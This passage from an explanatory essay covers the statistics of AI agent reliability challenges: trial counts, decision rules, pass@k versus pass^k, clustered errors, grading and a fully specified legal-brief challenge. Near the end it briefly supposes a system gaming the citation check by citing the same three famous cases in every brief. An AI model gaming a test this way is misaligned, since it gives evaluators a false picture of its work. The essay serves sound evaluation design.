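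The decision rule also determines whether an uncertain result counts as a pass. Taelin required 45 successes out of 50, so the observed success rate only had to reach the 90% threshold. In *AgentAssay* (2026), an agent passes only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate reaches the threshold. With 50 trials and a one-sided 95% bound, a rule like this would require 49 successes for Taelin's threshold. A prompt with a true success rate of 85% would then almost never have won the prize, but one with a true rate of 95% would have won only 28% of the time. Such a strict rule is sensible for a hospital buying software, but rather harsh for a prize meant to encourage people to enter.

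The success condition has to fix the number of trials, or at least the rule for stopping, in advance. A developer who keeps testing until the system succeeds 59 times in a row will eventually get that result. A system that fails once in twenty trials would need about 390 trials on average. Stopping early is fine if the statistical analysis accounts for it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, describes a method for comparing robots in which testing can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The method needs up to 32% fewer trials than a comparable test.

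### A hundred runs of one task

All these numbers hold only for independent trials, so they don't apply to 100 runs on one stack of receipts. The stack may be unusually easy or hard, and more runs on it can't show whether it is.

Statisticians split the uncertainty into two parts. If a tester draws M tasks at random and runs each one N times, the variance of the average score is

variance = (V + W/N)/M

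V is the variance of the true success rates across tasks. W is the average of p(1 − p) across tasks, where p is the success rate on each task, and it measures how much results vary between runs of the same task. Adding tasks reduces the error from both V and W, while adding runs of each task reduces only the error from W.

Suppose that success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. V is then 1/12 and W is 1/6, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works out. A tester who can afford 100 trials could divide them in several ways. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true average:

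| Tasks | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5 percentage points |
| 20 | 5 | 8 points |
| 5 | 20 | 14 points |
| 1 | 100 | 29 points |

The best way to estimate an average success rate is to run as many different tasks as possible, once each. Each trial is then an independent draw from the whole population, so the sample sizes in the previous table are valid. Estimating pass^k or finding out which tasks always fail still requires repeated runs.

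Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show that counting repeated runs as separate tasks understates the uncertainty in the average. They simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and got an average of about 48%. Treating the 400 results as separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The correct figure was 7.3 points, which widens the 95% interval from 43%–53% to roughly 34%–63%. When they increased the number of runs per task to 100, the incorrect standard error shrank further, although the test still covered only 20 tasks.

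Different tasks can be related too. A reading test may ask sixteen questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will get several of them wrong. Clustered standard errors correct for this by adding a term for every pair of results in the same group:

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄)

Here n is the number of results, s_i and s_j are two different results from the same group, s̄ is the overall average, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. If results in a group tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller applied the correction to DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and the standard error tripled. On a mathematics test that asks the same questions in several languages, it nearly doubled.

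The alternative is a statistical model that estimates how hard each task is and how much results vary between runs. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends one for NIST. Such a model requires more assumptions but gives a more precise estimate if they hold. NIST's *New Report* gives the example of two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, the models were more consistent on each question but varied more between questions. On logic questions, the reverse was true.

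NIST also distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of questions they represent. More pictures of the five scenes in Alexander and Vitor's bet would have measured accuracy on those scenes more precisely, but Marcus was asking about the wider population of scenes.

### Matching the measure to the purpose

If somebody can easily check the outputs and throw away the bad ones, pass@k is the natural measure, with k set to the number of attempts that person would make. The choice of measure can change the conclusion. Milletarì and Kundu compared two versions of Qwen3.8-27B, one with extra training, on 507 business tasks. The training raised the average success rate by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the type of business. But with 20 attempts per task, the two versions solved almost the same share of tasks at least once. The training would therefore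 help a company that serves each customer once, but make little difference to a user who can check 20 answers.

Pass@k also suits dangerous abilities, where a single success can cause harm. But comparisons are fair only when k is the same. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited developers' reports of results at or near zero. Anthropic had counted tasks solved at least once in 30 attempts, while Google had allowed between 5 and 30 attempts, depending on the task. A system that succeeds on 5% of attempts at each task would solve 23% of tasks with 5 attempts and 79% with 30.

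A low score is also less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker may try far more often than the tester did. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker with 1,000 independent attempts has less than a 5% chance of succeeding, a tester would need about 58,000 trials without a success. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies limits of this kind and warns that they hold only under assumptions that the tests don't check. For instance, a real attacker learns from failed attempts, so the attempts are not independent.

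When every failure reaches a user, pass^k is more informative, with k set to the number of times the user relies on the system. An accountant who totals receipts every week and wants a 95% chance of a year without a mistake needs a 99.9% success rate per trial. If each customer comes only once, the average success rate is enough to estimate the number of failures, and pass^k adds information about whether the same requests keep failing.

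Both measures treat all failures alike. If some failures are much worse than others, the parties can multiply the rate of each kind of failure by its cost and add up the results. Suppose one agent sends a badly formatted email in 8% of trials, at a cost of $5 each, and another refunds the wrong customer in 0.1% of trials, at a cost of $2,000 each. The second agent succeeds far more often, but its failures cost $2 per trial on average, compared with 40 cents for the first. Setting these costs takes judgment, so the parties have to agree on them in advance. They should also set a separate limit on the worst kind of failure, because an average can hide it. Even 1,000 trials of the second agent would have a 37% chance of including no wrong refunds.

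### Graders, faulty tasks and missing attempts

The terms should name the graders and the person who settles disputes. It helps if graders don't know whose work they are grading. If a language model does the grading, the International Network recommends comparing its grades with people's on a representative sample. The parties can also test their wording by separately grading the same twenty old results and comparing their grades. Surge's raters split five to five over the best llama picture, and a similar trial before the image bet started would have exposed its loose terms.

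A few faulty tasks can make a test that allows no failures very hard to pass. If 1% of the tasks have a wrong answer key, a perfect system has only a 5% chance of passing 299 trials without a failure. It is best to remove faulty tasks before the system sees them. Afterwards, people tend to look for faults only in the tasks that the system failed, and removing those raises its score. Anyone who reviews the tasks later should review all of them, without knowing which ones the system passed.

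The terms should require a public notice before each test and a full report after it, because a result picked from several attempts can mislead if the others go unreported. Researchers at Princeton University also want testers to publish full transcripts. They found the wrong charges and refunds on the airline tasks by reading such transcripts.

### The legal-brief challenge, rewritten

"An AI that reliably writes legal briefs without inventing cases" leaves nearly all of this open. Here is one way to fill it in:

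| Item | Terms |
|---|---|
| Claim | At least 99% of the system's briefs contain no invented case, and at least 90% are fit to file. |
| System | One named version, which the developer may not change after the start date. |
| Tasks | A law librarian picks 628 motions at random from those that lawyers file in American federal courts in the three months after the start date. |
| Trial | The system receives the case file as it stood before the motion and submits one brief within an hour, using at most $20 of computing. It may search legal databases for anything dated before the motion, and check and redraft as often as it likes. Nobody edits its work or chooses between drafts. |
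| Invented case | A citation that matches no real decision. A typing error doesn't count if the name, court and year identify a real one. A single invented case fails the brief. |
| Other errors | Invented quotations and misdescribed cases go into a separate public count, and the panel considers them when it decides whether a brief is fit to file. |
| Grading | A program looks up every citation, and a second librarian checks those it can't find. Three trial lawyers read 61 of the briefs, picked at random. A brief is unfit if two of them would refuse to sign it after an hour of editing. |
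| Decision rule | The system passes if at most 2 of the 628 briefs contain an invented case and at most 2 of the 61 are unfit. A late or missing brief counts as a failure on both checks. |
| Disputes | A retired judge, whom both sides name in advance, decides within two weeks without knowing who wrote the brief. |
| Faulty tasks | The first librarian replaces any incomplete case file before the system sees it. Nobody removes a task later. |
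| Reporting | The developer announces the test before it starts and publishes all 628 briefs, whatever the result. Another attempt needs a new announcement and new motions. |

A system that invents a case in one brief in a thousand, and writes one unfit brief in a hundred, would pass about 95% of the time. A system that invents a case in one brief in a hundred would pass the citation check about 5% of the time, and at one in fifty it would almost never pass.

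The terms also make it easy to compare the system with lawyers, because a lawyer has already filed a brief in each of the 628 cases. The same program and librarian can check those briefs, and the panel can read the lawyers' 61 briefs alongside the system's, with the names removed. If the panel rejects more than two of the lawyers' briefs, its standard is probably stricter than normal practice, and the system then only has to have no more briefs rejected than the lawyers did.

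Costa argues that a human baseline should state who the people were, how expert they were, and what tools and time they had. These lawyers are working professionals with clients, and some will have used AI. To compare the system with lawyers working without AI, the librarian could check another 628 briefs from before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The report of the result should mention that the lawyers will usually have had more than an hour.

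The claim that the system makes up fewer cases than lawyers do is separate and needs its own rule. This rule counts only the motions where exactly one of the two briefs contains an invented case. If the system and the lawyers were equally careful, each such brief would be equally likely to come from either side, and the chance that five out of five came from the lawyers would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. So the system passes if it has none of these briefs and the lawyers have at least 5, if it has 1 and they have at least 7, or if it has 2 and they have at least 9. If lawyers hardly ever invent cases, even 628 motions won't produce enough invented cases to show a difference.

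### When precise terms miss the point

A system could pass the citation check by citing the same three famous cases in every brief and ignoring all other law. The panel of lawyers is meant to catch this, but terms can still go wrong in unexpected ways, as Barnett found when the MATH benchmark turned out to be easier than he had assumed. The International Network warns that automatic grading can push testers towards measuring what a machine can score instead of what they wanted to know. Invented cases are easy to count, but it matters more whether a brief would help the client, and the rewritten challenge tests that on only 61 briefs.

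This is a good reason to keep some human judgment in the terms, but not to leave "reliably" undefined. The parties can state the purpose of the challenge in a sentence and let a judge change any term that defeats it, as long as the judge decides before seeing any results. After that, the judge should have discretion only over situations the parties didn't foresee.

For heart valves, Falk and Meeker recommend that testers also raise the strain on some parts until they break, to confirm that the test produces the kind of failure that matters in patients. A test that nothing fails may be too gentle. For legal briefs, testers could add fifty motions on points where hardly any earlier decisions exist, since a system with nothing real to cite may be more likely to make up a citation. They would report these results separately, because the added motions are not a random sample.

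The most practical objection to the rewritten challenge is its cost. It allows up to about $12,600 for computing and requires three lawyers to read 122 briefs each. That could be worthwhile for a court deciding whether to allow a product, but it is far too much for a $100 bet. Two friends could instead use 59 motions, allow no invented cases, and skip the panel. They would then need to write "95%" in the terms instead of "99%", and someone backing a system that invents a case in one brief out of a hundred would still lose the bet about 45% of the time.
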